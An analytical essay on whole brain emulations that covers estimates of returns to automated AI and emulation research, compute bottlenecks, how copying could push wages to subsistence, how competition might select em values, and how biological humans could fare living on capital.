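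Nobody can measure *p* for emulation software, because there is no working emulation to improve. In a passage that Shulman quotes, Hanson expected efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude to come easily at first and then become hard to find. This implies a high *p* that soon drops below 1, so progress would surge and then slow. The hardware estimates also suggest a slowdown, because the memory needed for one person's synapses is much harder to reduce than the computation. Chalmers adds that, beyond a certain point, emulating a brain better does not make it more intelligent. Shulman's loop could make ems cheaper and more numerous, but the ems would have to do some other kind of research to create something more intelligent than a human.

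### Returns to research on AI software

Economists can estimate how much research improves AI software because developers have years of data on it, but nobody can make the equivalent estimate for ems. Eth and Davidson use *r*, the AI counterpart of *p*, for the number of times that software doubles when cumulative research doubles once. They count a gain in capability as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. If AI systems did all the research, progress would accelerate if *r* were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1.

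Software progress might slow down only gradually. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With *r* = 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

The usual way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The answer depends heavily on what counts as efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several measurements. One study found that efficiency in pretraining, the main phase of training a language model, grew threefold a year. Another put the growth at only 1.5-fold for small models, and a third put it at tenfold for the whole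 process of building an AI system. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year. If staff were the only input and grew 2.5-fold, *r* would be

ln 3 / ln 2.5 = 1.2

for the first measurement, 0.4 for the second and 2.5 for the third. Staff are not the only input, either. Cunningham and colleagues recommend averaging the growth of staff, of computing for experiments and of computing for AI researchers, weighted by spending.

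The more careful estimates also fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on work by the research group Epoch AI, which used the number of people publishing in a field as a proxy for research effort. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) draw on later estimates of the same kind for three areas of AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combines published measurements of efficiency on fixed sets of tasks.

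| Software | Reported by | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Eth and Davidson | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer chess | Eth and Davidson | 0.8 | |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | Eth and Davidson | 1.6 | |
| Solvers for logical constraints | Eth and Davidson | 3.5 | |
| Linear programming | Eth and Davidson | 1.1 | |
| Three areas of AI research | Chan and colleagues | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 |
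| AI efficiency on fixed tasks | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Eth and Davidson raise their best guess to between 1 and 4, because most of these figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training. Chan and colleagues mention an upward bias in the estimates. Computing power grew very quickly over the years in question, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. With a fixed stock of chips, *r* would be lower.

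Chan and colleagues also work out how quickly progress would accelerate. They write d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ, where *A* is the quality of the software, *E* is research labour, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much extra researchers add, and *r* is λ/β. If AI systems do all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). The averages over the three areas are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

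The value of λ is unusual because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Most models of this kind cap λ at 1 on the grounds that researchers duplicate one another's work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same *r* lengthens the 17 months to about 23, which is a modest change. Whether *r* is really above 1 matters much more.

The standard model measures software quality with a single number, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the most gifted researcher in the field. Tadepalli finds this implausible. His model separates efficiency, the research that a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. Acceleration sustains itself only if the returns on both are greater than 1. If only efficiency improves, people remain the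 bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do, and if only capability improves, a fixed supply of computing is spread over more tasks. His central estimates of the returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and an explosion follows in 49 percent of his simulations. How fast efficiency improves accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

Ems would largely avoid the capability problem. A working em could do all the thinking in its original's job from the first day, and a project could copy its best researcher instead of hiring many students. An em research loop would therefore depend mainly on efficiency, where the AI evidence is most evenly balanced. But the AI figures are only a loose guide to em efficiency, because AI developers can replace one network with a completely different one that does the same job, while an em's engineers have to keep a particular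 mind intact.

### When computing power is scarce

Researchers need experiments to test their ideas, and in AI the experiments run on the same kind of chips as the automated researchers. If the supply of chips is fixed, a growing number of researchers might have to wait to run the same few experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used company data to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. They examined how computing power per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of computing, and from this estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, labs can readily use more of one in place of the other, and an explosion remains possible. If it is below 1, computing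 power eventually limits research however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved, so that even a fixed human workforce could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The two models give opposite results. The simpler one gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes labour and computing good substitutes. The other assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, so it counts how many experiments of that size a lab could run. Its estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

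Neither result deserves much confidence. The dataset has only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu took a figure for how OpenAI divided its computing between research and training in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. They admit that this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed, yet the second model is supposed to measure the effect of that number.

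Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways to work around the shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers with time to spare can remove bugs before a run, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and learn more from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. The argument about more efficient software is the weakest, because if better software also makes the largest systems larger, the experiments have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu's second model assumes that experiments grow in this way. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and ask for more data. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so his 49 percent figure doesn't account for this problem.

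Training time could limit progress as much as the supply of chips. Chan and colleagues put the length of the largest training runs at three months or more. Each generation in an AI research loop would take at least that long unless developers can improve a system without retraining it or make training much faster.

Ems need no training run, but their engineers would have to test every software change by running a whole em. A million H100-equivalents could run about 50 ems on the central estimate, so each version under test would leave room for one fewer researcher. Some faults, such as a slow loss of memory or judgement, might appear only after months of the em's life. At five times human speed, a subjective year of testing takes more than ten weeks of calendar time, and adding more em researchers would not shorten it.

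## Why would copying drive wages down to subsistence?

Copying would drive wages down because any job that pays more than an em's upkeep gives someone a reason to make another em for it. This argument is hard to fault for ems, provided there is enough hardware and nobody stops the copying. Even Bryan Caplan, an economist who told Hanson that most of *The Age of Em* was wrong, accepts it. The effect on human pay is less certain, because it depends on how cheap the hardware becomes and what else runs short.

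### From one lawyer to a whole trade

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She has no strong feelings about whether the world should contain more people like her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with none of these.

The copy could practise law immediately. Hanson thinks the lawyer might well agree to be copied if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which for her means earning some minimum income. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own brain and body, repay the loan from its wages, and still be glad to exist. Copying therefore doesn't depend on anyone being rich or generous, as long as lenders expect to be repaid.

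Most uploads might refuse such an offer, but one who accepts can keep making copies of herself until wages fall to the lowest income she will take. Hanson's argument requires only a few uploads like her, as long as there are enough that they can't conspire to keep wages high. There would then be more lawyers in total, but many of the original ones would be out of work, and a large fraction of practising lawyers would be copies of one person.

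A trade in which no upload has any training would hold out a little longer. Once its pay exceeded an upload's minimum income plus the cost of learning the work, someone could lend an upload the money to learn it. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson put the result as a sum:

wage = cost of running the em + training cost / number of trained copies + whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete

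If training costs $10 million and there are 100,000 copies, each copy has to earn back only $100 of it.

Exceptional talent would also lose most of its wage premium. In a passage from the book that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson points out that the most skilled ems can be as plentiful as any others. Employers who hire few lawyers today because janitors are cheaper would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

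Hanson expected some delays. People learn most jobs by working alongside others, so a labour market takes time to absorb newcomers. Early uploads would lack good bodies, which should protect janitors for longer than programmers. A large family of identical minds might also do badly at work that needs varied ideas.

### Why human births haven't had this effect

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks this argument describes the thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution fairly well. Farmland was scarce, technology improved slowly, and population growth used up the gains. Innovation then outpaced population growth, and wages rose. Caplan calls the Malthusian model "a colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans, but thinks it would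 finally work for minds that people can copy like software.

Human wages have stayed above subsistence because most people want far fewer children than they could have. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. If all nine survive and start families of the same size about 30 years later, the population doubles roughly every 14 years, about as fast as the world economy. Hanson expected the desire for large families to spread eventually, but only over many generations, and he thought an accelerating economy would soon grow faster than the human population possibly could.

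Ems could multiply as fast as factories could build hardware for them. The financial incentive to copy an em is also much stronger than the incentive to have a child, because whoever pays for a copy can collect a share of its earnings from the first day, while parents support a child for two decades and have no claim on its wages.

### A profession in numbers

Suppose 100,000 human contract lawyers each earn $200 an hour and will leave for other work if pay falls below $80. Clients hire twice as many lawyers whenever the price halves. An em lawyer does the same work at human speed. At first it costs $400 per working hour to run, including the hardware it occupies while it rests, but that cost halves every two years. Training costs are negligible, and ems will work for their upkeep.

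| Year | Hourly cost of an em | Hourly profit on the first new copy | Hourly wage after copying | Human lawyers | Em lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 | −$200 | $200 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 2 | $200 | $0 | $200 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 4 | $100 | $100 | $100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 6 | $50 | $50 | $50 | 0 | 400,000 |
| 8 | $25 | $25 | $25 | 0 | 800,000 |
| 10 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $12.50 | 0 | 1,600,000 |

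In year 4, the first new copy earns $200 an hour and costs $100 an hour to run. The $100 profit leads to more copying, which lowers the wage until it is also $100 and another copy would make no profit. When hardware prices next fall, running a copy costs less than the wage again, and copying resumes.

The wage in this example doesn't depend on how much clients want lawyers. If they hired only a fifth more lawyers each time the price halved, pay would still fall to $12.50, but fewer ems would do the work. Demand does affect total pay, which stays at $20 million an hour here and would grow if clients responded more strongly to lower prices. When an audience member asked Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, how wages could fall in a fast-growing economy, he answered that the number of workers would rise much faster than wages fell.

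Falling hardware prices also make the loans riskier. A computer whose rent halves every two years earns half its lifetime rent in the first two, so a lender would want most of the money back quickly. Another questioner at the same talk asked whether it would be better to wait a year and buy two copies for the price of one. In a competitive trade, waiting wouldn't make sense because the profit would be gone by then.

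Unlike a human's minimum diet, an em's subsistence level is therefore not fixed. In *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects em wages to keep falling with the cost of computing throughout the em era.

### Where the fall would stop

Wages would stop falling at the higher of two limits. Hanson's subsistence limit is the point at which a lower income would damage an em's work so much that the em could no longer earn even that lower income. His values limit, or acceptance limit, is the wage at which almost no capable em thinks another copy is worth making.

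Suppose no competent em lawyer will work for less than $30 an hour. In the example, pay would stop falling at $30 by year 8, with about 667,000 ems at work. By year 10, each em would cost $12.50 an hour to run, leaving it $17.50 an hour to spare.

Hanson acknowledges that few people today who would make productive ems would work for bare subsistence. He expects the lowest wage ems will accept to fall, because those willing to work for the least would make the most copies of themselves. The typical em's preferences affect wages much less than those of the least demanding ems who can do the job.

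Hanson's estimates of the final gap between wages and subsistence vary. In a reply to a review of the book, he guessed that a typical em would earn about 10 percent more than subsistence. In his summary of the book, almost all wages fall to about four times the cost of hardware and utilities or less once 1,000 humans have been scanned and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. As long as hardware costs halve every two years, even the larger gap makes little difference, because wages at four times cost would fall to any given level four years later than in the table, and wages at 10 percent above cost about three months later.

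Some ems could also undercut others by not resting. Hanson told io9 that a copy who works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much hardware per working hour as one who also rests for sixteen hours. If enough ems accepted such short lives, the wages in the table would fall by up to two-thirds.

### Could ems hold out for more?

All the copies of one person, which Hanson calls a clan, might agree to limit their numbers and charge more. Hanson raised this possibility in 1994, and clans would have a reason to do it because they have to recover what they spend on training. But if a clan raises its price, clients can hire the next best clan instead.

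In *Boost For Being Best*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates how much the best clan could gain. If people's productivity at a task varies as much as wages do today, the best of ten billion people is four to five times as productive as the median person, but only just over 3 percent more productive than the second best. The best clan could therefore charge about 3 percent more, or take 20 more minutes of leisure in a ten-hour working day. If the top two clans colluded against the third, they could take 30 and 10 extra minutes. Hanson considers these figures too low, partly because exceptional ability is probably more common than he assumed.

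To double pay, a cartel would need to control everyone at least half as productive as the best person, which on Hanson's distribution is more than a million people. Collusion would be much easier at the start, when only a few people had been scanned, or if one company controlled the scanners.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that even a small wage premium would collapse. A copy facing deletion would rather work for one cent less than the clan demands, and a single defector could fill the market with its own copies. Hanson replied that enforced contracts would prevent this, and that clans without them would go bankrupt because they couldn't recover their training costs. He didn't explain who would enforce the contracts against an em with nothing to lose. If the commenter is right, wages would be even closer to the cost of hardware.

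Hanson also expects some "open source" ems to let anyone copy them and put them to work for the price of the hardware. Other ems could then charge extra only for being better at the job.

Caplan's objections support the same conclusion. On Econlib in 2016, he asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and why they wouldn't threaten ems with pain or death. Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asked Caplan for evidence that such workers do best in modern jobs. When Hanson added that threats seem to help only with routine physical labour, Caplan objected that the research covers workers who are free to quit, citing Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly while fearing execution.

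One example doesn't show which workers would be most productive, but this hardly affects wages. Docile ems would accept subsistence pay, and an owner who forced ems to work would still have to cover their upkeep. On Econlib (2011), Caplan agreed with Hanson that both human and machine wages would fall to subsistence. He expects people to live well anyway on income from land and capital, though that depends on who owns those assets.

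Caplan also argues that zoning, scarce resources and other bottlenecks would greatly slow an em economy. These bottlenecks could delay the fall in wages by slowing hardware construction, but unless the delay is permanent, copying resumes whenever more hardware becomes available.

### Laws against copying

A government could forbid copying, limit it or set a minimum wage for ems. Hanson usually replies that the work would move elsewhere. He told io9 that if most countries were cautious, the em economy would grow in the few that weren't, and those places would soon dominate the world. Ems abroad could draft contracts for clients at home, so a national ban would protect local lawyers only if the government blocked imported legal work too. In the 2012 talk, Hanson said only "very draconian intervention globally" could stop wages from falling.

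Even a worldwide rule that kept wages high would give people a strong reason to cheat. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines an em that costs $10 a year to create while the market wage is $100. Anyone with a hidden computer could keep the difference by copying an em against its will and forcing it to work. He compares this with the economist Paul Krugman's account of serfdom, which died out in crowded medieval Europe because free labour was cheap, but took hold in Russia in the sixteenth century after new land made labour scarce and expensive. Hanson concludes that letting wages fall is the more reliable protection against slavery.

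Enforcing such a rule, he argues, could require inspectors to examine every object that might contain a computer. That would be true only if an em could fit in a small machine. The roughly 20,000 data-centre chips that a detailed emulation needs today would be hard to hide. A ban would therefore be easiest to enforce while ems were still too expensive to affect most wages.

Hanson prefers a tax on copies to a ban. In year 8 of the example, a tax of $25 an hour on each em would raise the wage to $50, leave 400,000 ems at work and bring in $10 million an hour. Evading the tax would be as profitable as evading a minimum wage of $50, so the tax would need the same kind of enforcement. Hanson also notes that, counted per copy, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

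### Jobs only humans can do, and gains from trade

Some customers will always want a human. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) explains how a mild preference of this kind could keep much of the economy's income in human hands. Suppose people get the satisfaction

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

from *K* units of machine-made goods and *L* units of goods that only humans can provide, such as live concerts. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction in total, but people get tired of having more of them. With one unit of each, machine-made goods take 91 percent of spending. If machines then make ten units while the supply of concerts stays the same, the share drops to about 1 percent, because another machine-made good is worth almost nothing.

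The essay nevertheless concludes that such jobs probably won't keep labour's share of income high. Land, patented goods and weapons could also remain scarce or valuable. Concerts take up time that people might prefer to spend on much better machine-made entertainment. The whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector now accounts for 1.1 percent of GDP, and its wages for less than 0.6 percent. Demand for human performers wouldn't help ems, and displaced lawyers seeking the same jobs would push down performers' pay.

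Many economists expect gains from trade to protect human workers more generally. Even if ems were better at every job, people could specialise in the work at which their disadvantage was smallest. Barnett agrees that they could find work, but points out that comparative advantage sets no lower limit on wages. Both sides could gain from trade even if people earned too little to buy food. If an em drafts contracts for $12.50 an hour, a human who is no better at it can't charge more.

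Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a similar result for AI that can do every job, and the mathematics also applies to ems. Human wages end up at or below the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. This limit holds even for jobs that people still do, because employers would automate any job that paid more.

That limit could still be a good wage if computing power remained valuable. In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their pre-AI level, because workers could always withdraw and produce among themselves as before. The argument assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Workers who withdrew would also need land and energy, and an economy full of machines might outbid them for both.

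In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Philip Trammell explains why a fall in one trade's wages doesn't necessarily spread to the whole economy. Adding machine workers is like adding people, so wages needn't fall if tools, buildings and everything else grow in proportion. The outcome depends on how much capital it takes to make a machine worker. In his simplest model, if capital initially earns a third of all income, cutting the cost of these workers to an eighth halves wages. In the lawyers' example, the same change cuts wages to an eighth. The results differ because ems in a single profession hardly affect the price of hardware, while ems in every profession compete for it and make capital more valuable.

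So the example probably exaggerates how quickly wages would fall across the economy, but sufficiently cheap ems would still push them very low, and scarce land and energy would push them lower. Barnett estimates a one-in-three chance that human wages fall below human subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100, though these estimates are about AI rather than ems.

### While hardware is scarce

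The argument so far assumes that anyone who wants to run another em can rent a computer for close to what it costs to provide. Early on, there might be far too few computers for that. At the end of 2026, the world's AI chips could run about 2,000 detailed emulations, which would be too few to lower pay in most professions.

Suppose the hardware for an em lawyer costs $25 an hour to provide, as in year 8 of the example, but there is only enough of it for 50,000 ems. Together with the 100,000 human lawyers, that makes 150,000 lawyers, and the wage settles at about $133 an hour. Any number of ems would like the work, so they bid up the hardware's rent to nearly $133 an hour. Its owners make about $108 an hour on each em, or $5.4 million an hour in total. The ems are already at subsistence, even though the human lawyers still earn two-thirds of their old pay.

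Those profits pay for more hardware. As it arrives, rents and wages fall together until 800,000 ems are working and both reach $25. Someone who owned the only competent em lawyer could demand a share of the early profits, but competition from a few rival lawyers would return that share to the hardware owners.

Human wages across the economy might even rise at first. In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, expensive machines take only the few jobs in which they have the greatest advantage, and they make people in the remaining jobs more productive. In Restrepo's model, computing power starts out very valuable and becomes less so as more of it is built, while total wages rise gradually. Workers whose tasks are being automated can still lose pay for a time. If hardware is already plentiful when machines become able to do a job, there is no initial period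 of scarcity, and pay drops at once for workers with no other tasks to move to.

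## What societies could follow, and who would gain or lose?

If ems earn little more than the cost of their hardware, the ems who cope best with such low pay will shape their society. Hanson expects them to be hard-working people who are glad to be alive. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 emulation report, fears that competition could eventually remove whatever makes life worth living. Shulman expects lineages whose members are willing to die for one another. Biological humans would have to live on what they own. They could become very rich, but only if they owned something to begin with and the ems let them keep it.

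### How copying selects values

In his 1994 essay, Hanson describes the process as Darwinian evolution, with money taking the place of food:

1. Ems differ in the lowest income at which they think another copy is worth making.
2. As wages fall, the more demanding ems stop making copies.
3. The least demanding carry on, and their copies share their attitude.
4. The extra workers push wages down further, so more of the others stop.

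Suppose that only one em in 1,000 will still make copies at the current wage. If that em's lineage doubles every month, it makes up half the population after ten months and 99.9 percent after twenty. A human group that doubles every 14 years, roughly as fast as the Hutterites could, would need 280 years to reach 99.9 percent from the same starting share, and only if every child shared its parents' wish for a large family.

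Children often don't keep such wishes. Let *k* be the number of children per parent (half the number per couple), and *q* the chance that a child keeps the parents' values. The group holding those values changes in size by a factor of *kq* each generation. If couples have three children (*k* = 1.5) and half of the children abandon the values (*q* = 0.5), *kq* is 0.75 and the group shrinks. A copied em starts with the same memories, habits and wishes as the original, and it has no childhood in which friends or teachers could change them. Its *q* is close to 1, so any value that leaves an em with slightly more successors than its rivals will spread.

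Ems' values would still drift after copying, as they aged and met different circumstances, though an employer could go back to a saved state. Hanson expects investors to speed up the selection by looking for capable ems with extreme and pliable values, since these are the most likely to repay the price of a new brain and body. He says someone might also test drug-like changes, or even torture, on one copy after another from the same starting point. He doesn't recommend this, and suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

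It may not take much selection to find people willing to be copied. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post on LessWrong, pointed out that people need only agree to let copies of themselves be created who will earn low wages. An egoist who feels no connection to those copies might agree at once. The copies would then live with the result of someone else's consent, although a copy that hated its life would probably be a poor worker.

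In the long run, Hanson expects selection to favour whatever earns a lineage the highest return on its money. Ems who copied themselves for its own sake would multiply for a while and then run out of money. Leisure would survive only where it improved ems' work enough to make up for the time it took. Ems who regarded the end of one copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken party would also do well, because they could accept risky or very short jobs that others refused.

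### Hanson's society of short lives

Most ems in *The Age of Em* are what Hanson calls "spurs", copies that begin at the start of a working day and end or retire by its close. Many of their tasks take about an hour of subjective time. Longer-lived ems work perhaps 12 hours a day, or 72 hours in a six-day week. Hanson notes in *Caplan on Age of Em* that men in the United States, France and Germany worked similar hours between about 1820 and 1850, averaging 68 to 75 a week.

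About a thousand clans earn most of the wages, and everyone knows each clan by a single name, such as "John". A typical em is as exceptional as an Olympic champion or a head of state, and has a subjective age of 50 or more. Children are rare. After a few subjective centuries, a mind becomes too inflexible to compete and retires to a slower speed. Hanson considers slow retirement very cheap, though memory costs would make it much less cheap on current hardware.

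Ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities, where cooling pipes take up about half the volume. Fast ems have to live close together to hold a conversation. They have little reason to travel, because at 1,000 times human speed a one-hour flight feels like about 40 days.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes an odd way that employers could use ems. An em takes a holiday every day, and each morning its employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, although the ems spend 99.9 percent of their combined time working.

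### When competition changes the mind itself

Hanson's ems stay recognisably human because he assumes that nobody will understand brains well enough to make more than a limited set of tweaks. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) does not make that assumption. In one of its scenarios, uploads learn to connect parts of different minds. They hire an arithmetic module for their accounts, then a language module to put their thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to run their lives. Uploads that keep their minds whole lose to more efficient competitors. The result could be a rich, technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In the other scenario, workers remain conscious but do nothing except repetitive work.

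Bostrom argues that we have no good reason to rule out either outcome, though he doesn't predict them. He considers one possible reason at length. Humans and other animals put a lot of effort into song, dance and display, apparently because these are hard-to-fake signals of fitness, and future minds might keep them for the same purpose. But much display serves to attract mates, which copies don't need, and an auditor could inspect an upload's abilities directly. These points weaken the case that competition would protect art and play, though they don't show that endless drudgery would be the most productive way to live.

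Hanson thinks ems are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, because the brain is so complex. He expects inclinations, such as those towards art, sex or parenting, to weaken instead. He and Bostrom may partly be describing different periods. Hanson's 1994 essay ends the upload era at about the point when people can merge minds or split parts off them, which is where the outsourcing Bostrom describes begins.

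Alexander thinks simple tweaks could cause much of the harm. An employer could give every em the equivalent of a strong stimulant, without the bodily side effects, and control the reward centre of its brain. Workers might then never want to think about anything but their task. Hanson's doubts about threats of pain don't address this kind of control over pleasure and attention.

Caplan (2016) expects that most ems would effectively be slaves "with little human personality", partly because most people, and therefore most legal systems, wouldn't regard them as human. Hanson doesn't rule out slavery but sees no good reason to expect it for most ems, since most people in history weren't slaves, even when competition was strong.

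### Lineages that sacrifice their members

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) leaves ems' minds intact but changes their loyalties. He describes a superorganism, a group of related ems who will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The group can save an em at its most productive moment, run a fresh copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group can also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest. Loyalty matters here because ems who cared mainly about themselves would try to escape.

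When everyone lives near subsistence, a group with a modest advantage can price others out. Suppose hardware rents for $10 an hour and an ordinary em produces $10 worth of work an hour. A group whose members each produce $12 worth can bid the rent up to $12, and the ordinary em can no longer afford to run.

Shulman describes a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90 percent of its own population in retaliation. Self-concerned ems would each face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism could treat the loss as routine deletion and rebuild. If its numbers doubled every month, it would recover in a little over three months. The example is too generous to the attacker, though, because Shulman has it rebuild with the spoils of a country it has just destroyed.

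Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, replies that evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones. Copies that are repeatedly reset to one saved state also lose what they learned on the job. He thinks ems could get most of the benefits through property and contracts, for example by agreeing before they are copied that they will end when they can no longer pay for their hardware.

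Hanson's spurs already accept short lives, so the remaining dispute is mainly about how far loyalty extends beyond a team or clan. His historical evidence is weaker here because it comes from creatures that couldn't copy themselves exactly. The objection about lost learning applies even to exact copies, so superorganisms would probably do best in jobs where trust matters more than experience. Shulman's example is a police force or bureaucracy with one copy for every resident, which could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

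### Living on capital

Biological humans would lose most of their wages, but the owners of computers, factories and land could earn far more. Hanson argues that most people would come out ahead if they held a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads. Suppose someone earns $60,000 a year when the return on capital is 5 percent, and uploads then cut the wage to zero and raise the return to 40 percent.

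| Wealth when the ems arrive | Yearly income before | Yearly income after |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $0 |
| $50,000 | $62,500 | $20,000 |
| $171,000 | $68,600 | $68,600 |
| $1,000,000 | $110,000 | $400,000 |

The break-even level of wealth is the lost wage divided by the rise in the return, or $60,000 / 0.35, which is about $171,000. Even someone with more than that could lose if all their wealth were in a house that ems had no use for. Hanson suggested that people might sell shares of their future wages in advance and buy mutual funds with the proceeds. He also warned that people might choose not to, and later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

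Caplan (2016) objects to Hanson's description of humans as "marginalized", since the people who own most of the economy would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". He had earlier summed up this future as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who thought growing populations make people richer. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan’s Case For Socialism* replied that this means plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, as Karl Marx forecast. Judging by the figures in the table, ThinkProgress is right about anyone who starts with nothing. James Hughes, a bioethicist who debated the scenario with Hanson by email in 2006, made a similar point about the billions of people who live on a few dollars a day, and called for a guaranteed basic income.

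Humans could also grow richer while losing nearly all their share of the economy. Suppose they own everything at the start, the economy doubles every month, and human wealth doubles every two months because people spend part of their returns. After a year they are 64 times as rich but own only 1.6 percent of the economy. Bostrom would consider it a disaster if the share held by beings who still enjoy life shrank in a similar way, even if none of them lost any property, because others would have used up resources that could have supported better lives.

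Hanson cites inequality as a reason to hurry. He argues that if politics delays uploading while computers keep getting cheaper, the first few dozen people scanned can make more copies, run them faster and fill almost every job before anyone else can compete. That may be true of competition among uploads, but a delay would also give governments time to spread ownership among everyone else.

### Taxing copies instead of banning them

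Hanson argues that a tax could compensate the losers and still leave everyone else better off. In the earlier example, an em lawyer costs $25 an hour by year 8. A ban would keep 100,000 human lawyers at work for $200 an hour each. If the government instead taxed each em lawyer $37.50 an hour, clients would pay $62.50, and the $20 million an hour they already spend would buy the work of 320,000 lawyers. The tax would raise $12 million an hour, or $120 for each displaced human. Together with the $80 an hour they can earn elsewhere, this would restore their old income.

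The calculation holds only while other jobs still pay $80. If ems have taken those jobs as well, each displaced lawyer needs the full $200, and no tax on this trade can raise that much, because part of what clients spend goes to hardware. The rest would have to come from capital income. Hanson also warned that governments have trouble identifying who loses and have often failed to make deals of this kind.

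In their debate, Hanson and Hughes disagreed about who the losers would be. Hughes wanted to redistribute from rich to poor. Hanson asked which poor he meant, since an em has the lowest income but may belong to an enormously rich clan, while a human with a higher income may be closer to starvation because food costs more than an em's upkeep. Hughes also proposed working-time rules, such as a law reserving 30 percent of every upload's computing time for its own enrichment. He accepted Hanson's point that keeping em wages high would require global governance.

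Bostrom proposes a different tax but reaches the same conclusion. He would tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that still enjoy their lives. This would keep most of the economic gain that a ban would lose, but a country that did it alone would fall behind less scrupulous rivals. He therefore thinks that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could control the process. Such an order could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, so it carries a serious danger of its own.

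### Would slow owners keep their property?

Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that ems would treat humans as people now treat pensioners, who own a great deal but are rarely robbed. Ems would depend on the same courts and financial markets as humans, and retired ems would also be slow, wealthy and vulnerable.

Caplan replies that even a small risk grows quickly when many generations of ems pass in one human year. If each generation has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance over *n* generations is

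1 − 0.995^*n*

Caplan's result of about 40 percent a year requires roughly 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times human speed, with 25 subjective years to a generation, there would be 40, and the chance would be 18 percent. At five times human speed it would be 0.1 percent. The 0.5 percent risk per generation is invented and needn't stay constant, but in this calculation the danger depends heavily on speed. At Hanson's typical speed, property law would have to last 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year, roughly the time since the Norman Conquest. If a shareholder took a week to notice a problem, 19 subjective years would have passed.

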